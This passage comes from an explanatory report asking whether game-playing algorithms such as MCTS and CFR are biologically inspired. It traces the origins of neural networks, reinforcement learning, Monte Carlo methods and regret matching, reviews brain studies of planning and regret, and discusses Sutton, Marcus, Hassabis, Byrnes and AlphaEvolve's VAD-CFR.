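Li and colleagues report only one evolutionary run, so another run might produce different rules. They compared the result only with other tabular methods and have no proof that it converges.

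## What counts as biological inspiration

Pluribus and VAD-CFR contain no neural networks, but that alone does not show that biology played no part in their design. AlphaEvolve, which wrote VAD-CFR's rules, keeps the better versions of a program and varies them again, an idea that computer scientists borrowed from natural selection. "Non-neural" describes what a program is made of. "Biologically inspired" describes how it relates to living things, and people use the phrase for at least four different claims:

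- The idea came from biology, because its inventors drew on studies of nerve cells, animals or human behaviour.
- The method resembles something that brains do, wherever the idea came from.
- Researchers have checked that resemblance against biological data, such as brain recordings or people's choices.
- The method copies the brain's hardware, or it copies only the brain's function.

The distinction between hardware and function comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that scientists can explain any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A person and a pocket calculator solve the same problem when they add two numbers, but use different procedures and parts.

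The function of a nerve circuit is often much easier to copy than its mechanism. The forum post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of a circuit of about thirty nerve cells in the digestive system of lobsters. After decades of work, biologists still cannot fully explain how the cells produce their regular rhythm, but a programmer can produce one with a single line of code. The post therefore uses "brain-inspired" only for copying the brain's high-level algorithms, not details such as the electrical pulses of individual cells.

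A method can have a biological origin without using a neural network. For example, a program that learns from rewards and stores its estimates in a table uses a learning rule that comes partly from animal psychology. A neural network can also contain parts that were not inspired by biology.

### Neural networks and how they learn

Artificial neurons have a clear biological origin. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and in the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a learning machine, the perceptron, from similar units.

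Artificial neurons resemble real ones only loosely. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that real neurons tire, respond to hormones and carry out several steps of processing within a single cell, and that other brain cells also process signals. He considers some of the usual objections weak. Real neurons send all-or-nothing pulses while artificial ones pass on continuous numbers, but the rate of the pulses is continuous too. He is also sceptical of some claimed likenesses. Researchers who promoted the rule that replaces a negative total with zero called it biologically plausible, but its output can grow without limit, whereas a real neuron has a maximum firing rate.

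Convolutional networks, the kind AlphaGo used, have a more specific biological source. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in small patches of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima based a layered network on this finding in 1980, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues later trained similar networks to read handwriting. Convolutional networks copy the cortex only loosely, since they apply exactly the same weights at every position and nobody knows of a mechanism that would keep the connections of separate brain cells identical.

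Čevora describes a study by Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven that found similarities between the internal states of a deep convolutional network and human brain activity in response to the same images. Both recognise simple patterns first and combine them into complex ones. Čevora objects that engineers designed the network to work this way, so the match reflects their decision. This weakens the argument that training independently produced the brain's solution, but the study still counts as a check against biological data.

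Backpropagation calculates how to change each weight in a neural network after an error, using the chain rule of calculus to work backwards from the output layer. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors in computer programs. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it the standard way to train neural networks in 1986. Čevora dismisses the idea that it began as an imitation of the brain.

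Many researchers doubt that brains learn by backpropagation. Nerve fibres normally carry signals in one direction, so the errors would need another route back. In *Ajemian detangles neural nets*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Holmes (2019) adds that backpropagation requires the whole network to work in lockstep, while brain cells mostly act locally and at their own pace. Čevora thinks the one-way objection is not decisive, because groups of neurons have feedback connections that could carry errors. But he says nobody has convincingly shown this happening, although it should be easy to observe if it were common. AlphaGo's networks therefore combined units inspired by biology with a learning procedure from mathematics.

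Reinforcement learning draws on both animal psychology and the mathematics of optimal control. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes and observed that they gradually repeated the actions that let them out. Richard Bellman developed his mathematics of optimal control in the 1950s. Researchers later applied the theory to the brain. Coricelli, Dolan and Sirigu (2007) explain in *Brain, emotion and decision making* that once an animal has learned to expect a reward, its dopamine cells become active only when the result is better than expected, and their activity drops when it is worse. Several reinforcement learning algorithms learn from the same difference between expected and actual reward.

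Temporal-difference learning is the strongest case of biological inspiration in this report, because the idea came partly from animal behaviour and its prediction error later matched recordings of brain cells. The match does not extend to reinforcement learning methods that learn only from the final result, as AlphaGo's second policy network did in its first round of training.

### Where MCTS and CFR came from

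Monte Carlo methods came from physics. In 1946 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam was trying to work out the chance of winning a game of solitaire, and realised it would be easier to deal many games and count the wins. He and John von Neumann applied the idea to the movement of neutrons in nuclear weapons. The playouts in early Go programs are close to Ulam's idea, although Brügmann's Gobble also used simulated annealing, which comes from the physics of cooling metals.

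The rule for choosing which move to sample next came from statistics. In 1933 William Thompson asked how doctors should divide patients between two treatments while evidence about them is still coming in. Herbert Robbins gave the bandit problem its modern form in 1952, and UCB1 descends from his work. Thompson's question concerned medicine, but his answer came from probability theory and was not modelled on any biological process.

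CFR comes from game theory. In the 1950s James Hannan showed that a player in a repeated game can do about as well in the long run as the best fixed action chosen in hindsight. David Blackwell proved a more general result about a player who receives a list of payoffs in each round instead of one number. His theorem states when the player can push the average list towards a chosen target, whatever the opponent does. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) later applied the theorem to regret by filling the list with the player's regrets and making the target the set of lists with no positive numbers. A player who reaches the target has no regret left. The geometric proof of the regret matching bound, in which new regrets are at right angles to the old totals, uses the same idea.

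For each alternative to the player's latest action, the main procedure in their paper calculates how much more the player would have earned by using the alternative every time they chose that action. The player then switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to that regret, and otherwise repeats the latest action. CFR uses a simpler rule that ignores which action came last.

This work has a slight connection to psychology. Hart and Mas-Colell recommend their procedure because it does not require players to be fully rational. *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2001) describes a variant for players who know only their own past payoffs, and calls it "interpretable as a stimulus-response or reinforcement procedure", which is the language of animal learning. Hart (2005), in *Adaptive Heuristics*, presents regret-based rules as a link between the rational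 and behavioural views of decision-making. However, the 2000 paper supports its rule with a theorem about where play ends up, not with data on how people choose. Hart and Mas-Colell thought the rule was simple enough for people to follow, which is a weaker claim than that people do follow it.

### How far people look ahead

People also look ahead in games, so tree search might seem to imitate human thought. The best evidence comes from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*. They used a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many to memorise, but it is simple enough to model.

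Their model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row. It then grows a tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, discards moves that score much worse than the best one, and passes values back by minimax. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count.

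The researchers fitted the model to each of 40 people and tested it on moves not used in the fitting. It predicted 40.8% of them, far above chance. The size of its search tree correlated with how long people took to move (0.35), and the squares it examined resembled those that ten other players looked at (0.54). Thirty observers who tried to tell its games from human ones were right only 55.4% of the time.

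In a separate experiment, 30 people improved by about 90 Elo points over five sessions. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

These results support look-ahead in general rather than MCTS in particular. The model evaluates positions with a formula and uses minimax, so it is closer to an old chess program than to Crazy Stone. The team compared it with 22 alternatives, including a form of MCTS that used playouts, averages and a UCB bonus. They concluded that a successful model needs pattern-based evaluation, tree search and lapses of attention, and chose theirs as a simple example of that class. The estimated depth of four to six moves depends on the model. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the estimate fell when the model stopped searching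 once its choice was unlikely to change.

Other studies suggest that planning depth varies with the situation. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people solved problems that needed plans of one to eight steps, and the model that best matched their first plans looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* finds that people judge unfamiliar games with quick, shallow simulations. It compares this with an expert model, based on van Opheusden's, that searches about five moves deep. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) used the four-in-a-row game to study people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Such work can show which parts of the brain planning depends on, but it does not identify the algorithm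 the brain uses.

### What brain studies of regret measured

Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, studied 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. Each participant chose between two wheels of fortune that could win or lose 50 or 200 francs, then rated their feelings from −50 to +50. In some rounds they also saw what the other wheel would have paid.

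Healthy people felt bad about losing 50 francs when the wheel they had not chosen won 200, but were almost indifferent to the same loss when the other wheel lost more. Patients with orbitofrontal damage were happier when they won than when they lost, but their ratings did not depend on the other wheel. Three patients with frontal damage elsewhere reacted normally. Healthy people also learned to avoid choices they might regret and finished about 367 francs ahead on average, while the orbitofrontal patients lost 110. Because the researchers had designed the task so that the wheel with the higher expected value won less often, these results do not show that avoiding regret increases earnings in general.

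Brain scans and stimulation support the link between regret and the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Regret and its avoidance* (2005), Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues scanned people doing a similar task and found that activity in the middle part of this region and in two other areas rose with regret. A similar pattern reappeared just before people chose. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), people reported less regret after weak electrical stimulation over the region than after fake stimulation. *The Road Not Taken* (2012) reports that after rats made an error, cells in the same region briefly represented the place where the reward had been.

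*Neural signature of fictive learning signals in a sequential investment task* (2007) studied a quantity closer to the one CFR uses. It scanned 54 people as they played an investment game and calculated a "fictive error" for each round, the difference between what a player earned and what a different decision would have earned. This error strongly predicted how players changed their next investment, and it correlated with activity in brain areas that receive dopamine signals.

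All of these studies measured a comparison between what happened and what could have happened. CFR makes that comparison too, but it also keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set, weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent lead there, and averages its past strategies. None of the studies tested whether the brain takes these additional steps. People in the 2005 study became more averse to regret as the experiment went on, but that does not show that they kept a separate total for each action.

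Human regret can also change a choice in ways that regret matching would not. The 2007 review by Coricelli and colleagues describes an economic theory in which the value of choosing x over y is

```
U(x, y) = v(x) + c[v(x) − v(y)]
```

Here v is the ordinary value of an outcome and c is a function that adds regret or relief. The theory can explain a well-known inconsistency in people's choices. In one experiment, 82% of people preferred a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the experimenters removed the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The option with the $2,500 prize is worth $9 more on average in both cases, so regret matching would come to favour it in both over many rounds. According to the theory, people avoid the gamble when the alternative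 is certain because they expect to regret ending up with nothing.

### Why a later likeness is not an origin

These brain studies came too late to be a source for regret matching. Hannan and Blackwell worked in the 1950s, and Hart and Mas-Colell published their rule in 2000, four years before Camille's experiment. Ideas from computing did, however, shape the research on people. Van Opheusden and colleagues adapted their model from the AI literature on search, and the investment study took its hypothesis from reinforcement learning. The resemblance between the findings and the algorithms is therefore less surprising, since researchers were looking for quantities that the algorithms had already defined.

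An algorithm can also really resemble a biological process without borrowing from it. Anyone who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly benefits from comparing the result with how the alternatives would have turned out, so evolution and mathematicians could arrive at this comparison separately.

A useful test of whether a method is biologically inspired is whether its inventors used a particular finding about brains or behaviour. Artificial neurons, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning pass this test, while MCTS and CFR do not. The inventors of MCTS and CFR knew from their own experience what it is like to plan ahead or regret a choice, and the word "regret" certainly came from there. But if that were enough, long division would also be biologically inspired, and the label would not distinguish between methods.

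The table applies the four claims to each method. In the last column, "neither" means the inventors did not set out to copy the brain at any level.

| Method | Did the idea come from biology? | Does it resemble what brains do? | Have researchers checked it against biological data? | Does it copy hardware or function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | no; physics, statistics and game theory | partly; people look ahead selectively | yes, one version as a model of human moves | neither |
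| CFR | no; game theory | partly; people compare outcomes with alternatives | only that comparison, not the algorithm | neither |
| Convolutional networks | yes; nerve cells and the visual cortex | partly; both build complex patterns from simple ones | yes, with human brain activity | function, and a rough sketch of the wiring |
| Backpropagation | no; calculus | probably not in its standard form | no convincing evidence of it in the brain | neither |
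| Reinforcement learning | partly; animal psychology and control theory | partly; dopamine cells signal unexpected rewards | yes, with recordings of brain cells | function |

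## What the two cases show about intelligence without biological models

People who cite MCTS and CFR as proof that AI can advance without copying biology usually leave out the steps between the game results and the conclusion. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody modelled MCTS or CFR on a biological process.
2. Each algorithm was decisive for superhuman play, MCTS in Go and CFR in poker.
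3. Therefore AI can be superhuman at some demanding tasks without copying biology.
4. Therefore AI does not need to copy biology to reach general intelligence either.

The claim about origins is true, since the inventors worked from physics, statistics and game theory. The claim about superhuman play is harder to assess because "decisive" can mean two things.

### What "decisive" has to mean

A part can be decisive because the machine fails without it or because the machine needs nothing else of importance. The first does not imply the second, since a car needs its battery to start but also needs an engine. Only a program with no biologically inspired parts can show that superhuman play does not require any.

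AlphaGo used both tree search and neural networks. The networks of 2016 were not enough on their own, and even AlphaGo Zero's much stronger network lost more than 2,000 Elo points without search. But AlphaGo does not show that the networks were unnecessary, since in 2015 the best Go programs without neural networks still needed about four handicap stones against top professionals.

During the match against Lee Sedol, the neuroscientist Christof Koch gave a similar account in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. He wrote that tree search had not been good enough for world-class play until AlphaGo combined it with learning. He called its networks "distant descendants" of circuits in the brain and traced reinforcement learning to behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by learned associations between stimuli and responses.

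A version of MoGo, which used tree search without neural networks, won all 20 of its games against professionals on a very small 7×7 board. Its programmers had given it some knowledge of Go, but none of that knowledge came from biology. The result is a clean example of intelligence without a biological model, though much less impressive than AlphaGo's.

CFR is a much stronger example than MCTS of intelligence without biological models. The CFR programs Cepheus, Libratus and Pluribus contained no neural networks. Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals, and Cepheus plays limit hold'em almost perfectly. Depending on the program, researchers also compressed the data, grouped similar hands or recomputed strategies during play, but these additions came from engineering, poker knowledge and game theory. DeepStack beat professionals with a neural network a few weeks before Libratus did so without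 one, but Libratus's success shows that a neural network was not necessary.

Poker programs show that AI can be superhuman at some demanding tasks without copying biology. Deep Blue had already shown this in chess when it beat Kasparov in 1997, using alpha-beta search and a largely handwritten evaluation function. Poker programs extended the result to hidden information and bluffing, which seem much closer to human psychology than chess calculation does.

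### What makes these games easier than most problems

Chess, Go and poker have features that most human activities lack, and both algorithms depend on them.

| Feature of the games | How the algorithms use it | A task without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | MCTS works out the position after each simulated move, and CFR works through the possible deals and bets | Negotiating a contract, where the other side can make an offer that nobody has listed |
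| A clear result | Both algorithms score a finished game without any judgement | Teaching a child, where people disagree about what counts as success |
| Free simulation | Both algorithms can play millions of games at little cost | Testing a drug, where one trial can take years |

The ability to simulate games freely is especially valuable. A person who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 91,000. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used 29 million, more than 300 times as many. CFR also has to calculate what every other action would have earned against the same opponent. A negotiator cannot go back and make a different offer to the same person in the same mood. Outcome sampling, the version of CFR that plays out one game at a time, avoids this requirement but produces much noisier estimates.

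Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the difference between simulated and real problems is fundamental. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that mathematics resembles ordinary planning because a program can compute what follows from its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the "big world hypothesis" that Sutton shares with his former student Javed. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator or agent, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. The two men run a company that aims to build such agents, so they have a stake in the hypothesis. Still, it describes a difficulty that is missing from Go and poker, where the simulator and the real game are the same.

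Programs can manage without some of these advantages. MuZero learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules, and DeepNash, trained with the R-NaD method, reached human level in Stratego, which is far too large for tabular CFR. Both used neural networks, so neither succeeded without biological ideas.

Some problems outside games have the same advantages. A proof checker can determine whether a mathematical argument is valid, and a computer can run a piece of code as often as necessary. Tree search over a language model's text works best on such problems. The conclusion about "some demanding tasks" is therefore strongest for tasks that a computer can simulate or check exactly. These include valuable work in mathematics and engineering but exclude much of what people do in an ordinary day.

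### From some tasks to general intelligence

Two successes do not show how often non-biological methods fail. Someone could choose the same two examples whether such methods could master 10 out of 100 demanding skills or 90. General intelligence would also require one system to have most of these skills and to combine them.

Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind's MuZero was a general way of training specialists, since each game needed its own training. Sutton answered that the idea behind the program is fully general and that DeepMind had not tried to make one agent play everything. That is a fair defence of the method, but the argument still lacks an example of a general system.

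*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews the history of AI in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. These fields and poker give a rough idea of how well methods without neural networks have done.

| Field | Leading methods before neural networks | Superhuman without networks? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | alpha-beta search | yes | Stockfish added a small network in 2020 |
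| Poker | CFR | yes | networks reduced the need for expert knowledge |
| Go | tree search with patterns | no | AlphaGo added networks |
| Speech recognition | hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states that produce sounds | no | deep learning did much better |
| Computer vision | hand-designed features, such as edges | only in narrow tasks | convolutional networks did much better |

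Five fields are too few for a reliable success rate, and Sutton chose his four to make a different point. Still, Go has both exact rules and free simulation, and methods without networks stalled there, which suggests that those two conditions are not sufficient. The table also shows that a list of successes can mislead, since someone who looked only at chess and poker would conclude that networks are optional, while someone who looked only at speech and vision would conclude that they are necessary.

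The most obvious objection to the step from games to general intelligence is that the most general AI systems of 2026, large language models, are neural networks. Their success shows that one route to broad abilities used an idea from biology, but not that every route has to. Artificial neurons came from a simplified picture of nerve cells, while backpropagation came from calculus and the transformer design came from research on machine translation. Statisticians could perhaps have arrived at layered networks without thinking about the brain, since each unit adds up weighted inputs much as a standard regression formula does.

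Nobody has built a comparably general system without neural networks or proved that one is impossible. The poker results show that difficult mental skills do not always require brain-like machinery, but no number of poker victories could show whether general intelligence does.

### The comparison with flight

Many people bridge this gap with an analogy to flight. In the *Introduction* to their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds, started using wind tunnels and learned about aerodynamics. Aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. Russell and Norvig use the comparison to explain why AI researchers have spent little effort on the Turing test, which a computer passes if people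 cannot distinguish its written answers from a person's. Ford (2019) draws a similar parallel in the abstract of a talk, saying the Wrights asked about lift and stability instead of flapping and feathers.

The Wrights did study birds, however. In a letter of May 1900, reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur Wright describes how buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings in opposite directions. The brothers' gliders used the same twist, called wing-warping. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, reports that Wilbur had already tested the idea on a kite when he wrote that letter, and that Orville later said he could think of nothing original the brothers had learned from birds. Orville compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, since people notice how it works only once they know what to look for. Later recollections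 need some caution because the brothers spent years in lawsuits over who had invented wing-warping. The letter predates the lawsuits and shows that Wilbur watched birds closely, but we can't tell from it whether the birds suggested the idea or confirmed it.

Before the Wrights, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020), flapping wings misled inventors for centuries, while gliding birds led them to fixed, curved wings. Birds helped most when inventors looked for a principle and ignored the mechanism. Wing-warping was later replaced by a different mechanism based on the same principle. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie worried that twisting would weaken a wing, so he kept the wings rigid and added small moving surfaces, which became known as ailerons. Aircraft still turn by producing more lift on one side than the other, but no longer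 by twisting their wings as a buzzard does.

Birds also gave the Wrights a reason to try. In a 1909 deposition, Wilbur recalled their reasoning that if thousands of very different animals could fly, people might manage it too. The human brain gives AI researchers the same encouragement, because it proves that matter can produce general intelligence, whether or not anyone copies how it works.

The analogy with flight is also weaker in complicated environments. The Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel and compare designs without reference to birds. CFR's designers had a similar standard, because game theory defines equilibrium and exploitability without reference to human players. Russell and Norvig believe that AI as a whole has such a standard in rationality, which means choosing the action with the best expected outcome. They call it mathematically well defined and completely general,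 and say that designers can often work back from it to an agent that provably meets it. This describes CFR well. But they also say that perfect rationality is out of reach in complicated environments. There, an engineer cannot tell from the definition of the goal which approximation will work, and studying a working brain might still help.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's essay is the best-known case for general methods in AI. He argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while and then holds the programs back. The eventual breakthrough, he says, comes from search and learning, which improve as computers get faster. He recalls that after Deep Blue's victory, many chess researchers complained that people didn't play by brute-force search. He says researchers wanted machines to work the way they thought their own minds worked.

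Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, not against biological inspiration. He favours both search and learning, even though reinforcement learning comes partly from animal psychology. He uses AlphaGo as an example of combining the two, so the essay gives no reason to credit its search and ignore its neural networks.

The history of Go mostly supports him. MoGo's developers gained little from years of adding knowledge by hand, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without learning from human games. Poker supports him less clearly. Cepheus used about 900 core-years of computation, while Pluribus computed its basic strategy for a much larger game in about 1.4 core-years. The two are not directly comparable, because only Cepheus aimed at a near-perfect solution. But Pluribus could handle the larger game because researchers had worked out how to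 search with hidden information, and extra computation could not replace that insight. Without it, more search could make a strategy worse, as naive re-solving did in Brown and Sandholm's coin game.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). One of his objections was that convolutional networks owe much of their success to their human designers, who built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton had conceded part of this in his essay, where he wrote that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is also the part of these networks most clearly drawn from biology, specifically from work on the visual cortex of cats, so at least one idea from the brain survived the changes Sutton describes.

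His more recent statements make it even harder to cite him in arguments against biology. He told Patel that the old argument in AI had been settled in favour of search and learning, and that the success of neural networks at language had surprised him. But he thinks language models rely too heavily on human writing, and he would prefer machines that learn from their own experience, as animals do. He said that if researchers understood a squirrel, they would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

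In July 2026 Sutton left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient", and describes his aim as an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In a Chinese-language interview, *A Conversation with Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, 2026), he called for more brain-like computing, in which processing happens in many places at once and data stays where it is. He also said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had proved the value of learning from simulated experience, and that the industry had then neglected it in favour of human data.

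The 20-watt agent is still a goal. Hu (2026), in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, reports that Sutton cannot yet build the design he has in mind, and that general AI may be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. Sutton, then, rejects built-in human knowledge but still takes animals and brains as a guide.

### Marcus on built-in structure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected early on to the idea that AlphaGo was a triumph for neural networks alone. Many reports had treated the result of its match against Fan Hui as a defeat for Marvin Minsky and other pioneers who wanted to express intelligence in something like the language of logic. Marcus disagreed. Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over* reproduces part of his article on the match and summarises his view that the program was a hybrid. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that DeepMind had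 also overstated how far AlphaZero started from a blank slate, because its designers had built in tree search and other structure.

AlphaGo's design and the tests without search support him on this. MuZero is a partial counterexample, because it learned a model of each game instead of receiving the full rules, but engineers still wrote its search procedure. Networks that play without search come closer to working without built-in structure, though the strongest of them learned from programs that search.

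Marcus wants AI researchers to pay more attention to innateness, the abilities that people and animals have from birth or develop without being taught. He uses tree search as an example of useful built-in structure that does not come from biology, but he is not arguing that AI can do without biology. He expects living things to be a good guide to what else engineers should build in.

### Neuroscience as a source of ideas and a test of them

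Demis Hassabis, who led the company that built AlphaGo, had trained as a neuroscientist. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues give two reasons for AI researchers to study the brain. The brain can suggest new algorithms, in addition to those that come from mathematics and logic. It can also support existing ones, because finding a known algorithm in the brain is evidence that the algorithm could be part of a general intelligence. They treat biological plausibility as a guide rather than a strict requirement.

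One of the paper's examples of a borrowed idea is experience replay. DeepMind's early Atari program stored past moments of play and learned from them again later, and the paper connects this with the way the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, replays recent events. Long-Ji Lin had already used the technique in reinforcement learning in 1992, which shows how hard it is to trace the origin of an idea that several fields share.

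Neuroscience did not suggest either MCTS or CFR, but we can still test them by asking whether the brain does something similar. People look ahead selectively in games, and they compare what happened with what could have happened. By the standard of Hassabis and colleagues, both findings make it more likely that a general intelligence would plan and learn from alternatives. They are much weaker evidence for details such as visit counts or regret totals. Finding nothing similar in the brain would not show that an algorithm is bad, since CFR would still beat professionals at poker if people never felt regret.

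The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who taught Hassabis at MIT, made a stronger claim for biology. In MIT Technology Review's *Despite All Our Fancy AI, Solving Intelligence Remains "the Greatest Problem in Science"* (2017), he says that AlphaGo and self-driving cars had brought AI no closer to human intelligence, and that combining such programs would not achieve it. He expected the next breakthroughs to come from neuroscience. He was right about combining game programs, but his forecast about neuroscience has not held up well so far. The largest advance since then came from training transformers, which Google researchers had introduced five months before he spoke, on more data with more computation.

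Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who argued with gwern about whether networks can do tree search, takes a middle position. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he recommends copying the brain's algorithms but not its physical details. He argues that there is no reason to expect natural selection to produce designs that people can follow. He compares the brain with an electronic circuit that a computer evolved by trial and error in 1996. The circuit used only 37 logic gates and worked partly through side effects that no engineer would have planned, so a system like this can work in a complicated way even when its function is simple.

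Byrnes therefore expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a worm with a hundred neurons. Any feature of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to some rare event, and researchers would have to find out which. With human intelligence, they already know what they want to explain, such as how people hold a conversation or invent a tool. He thinks the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. That broad description also fits MuZero. Byrnes says his belief that researchers already roughly understand the neocortex's algorithms is a gut feeling, and that many neuroscientists who know more than he does disagree.

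He also disagrees with Sutton about energy. Byrnes estimates that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker, so he sees no need to match the brain's efficiency. Sutton has made that efficiency one of his main goals. Another commenter on Byrnes's post agreed with Sutton about robots, which have to carry their computers.

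Byrnes's position does not directly contradict the four-step argument. He thinks copying the brain's algorithms is a promising way to build general AI, and other approaches could also work even if he is right. The flight example supports him to some extent, because Wilbur Wright also thought people had a better chance of matching birds' knowledge than nature's machinery.

### When a neural network writes the algorithm

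Neural networks now help design the algorithms that people cite as alternatives to them. AlphaEvolve, which relies on a language model, has produced new search rules for MCTS and a version of CFR called VAD-CFR. VAD-CFR contains no neural network, but a neural network generated its new rules.

VAD-CFR is not biologically inspired in any useful sense. The language model that developed it started from CFR+, a human-written algorithm, so the central idea still came from game theory.

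VAD-CFR does weaken the idea, which the two cases might suggest, that research without neural networks can form a separate path to better AI. It did better on most of the games in the 2026 comparison than the versions of CFR that researchers had improved by hand for more than a decade, so finding the best non-neural algorithm may now require a neural network.

AlphaEvolve also fits the closing advice of Sutton's essay, to build methods that make discoveries instead of building in discoveries people have already made. Patel asked him whether the essay's lesson would still apply if AI systems could do research and their number grew as fast as computing power, since detailed hand-crafting would then become cheap. Sutton replied that the lesson was only an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

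A simpler version of VAD-CFR typically did better than the full version on games that AlphaEvolve had not used to select the algorithm. The complexity that AlphaEvolve could easily add did not help there, but this is early evidence from one evolutionary run on small games.
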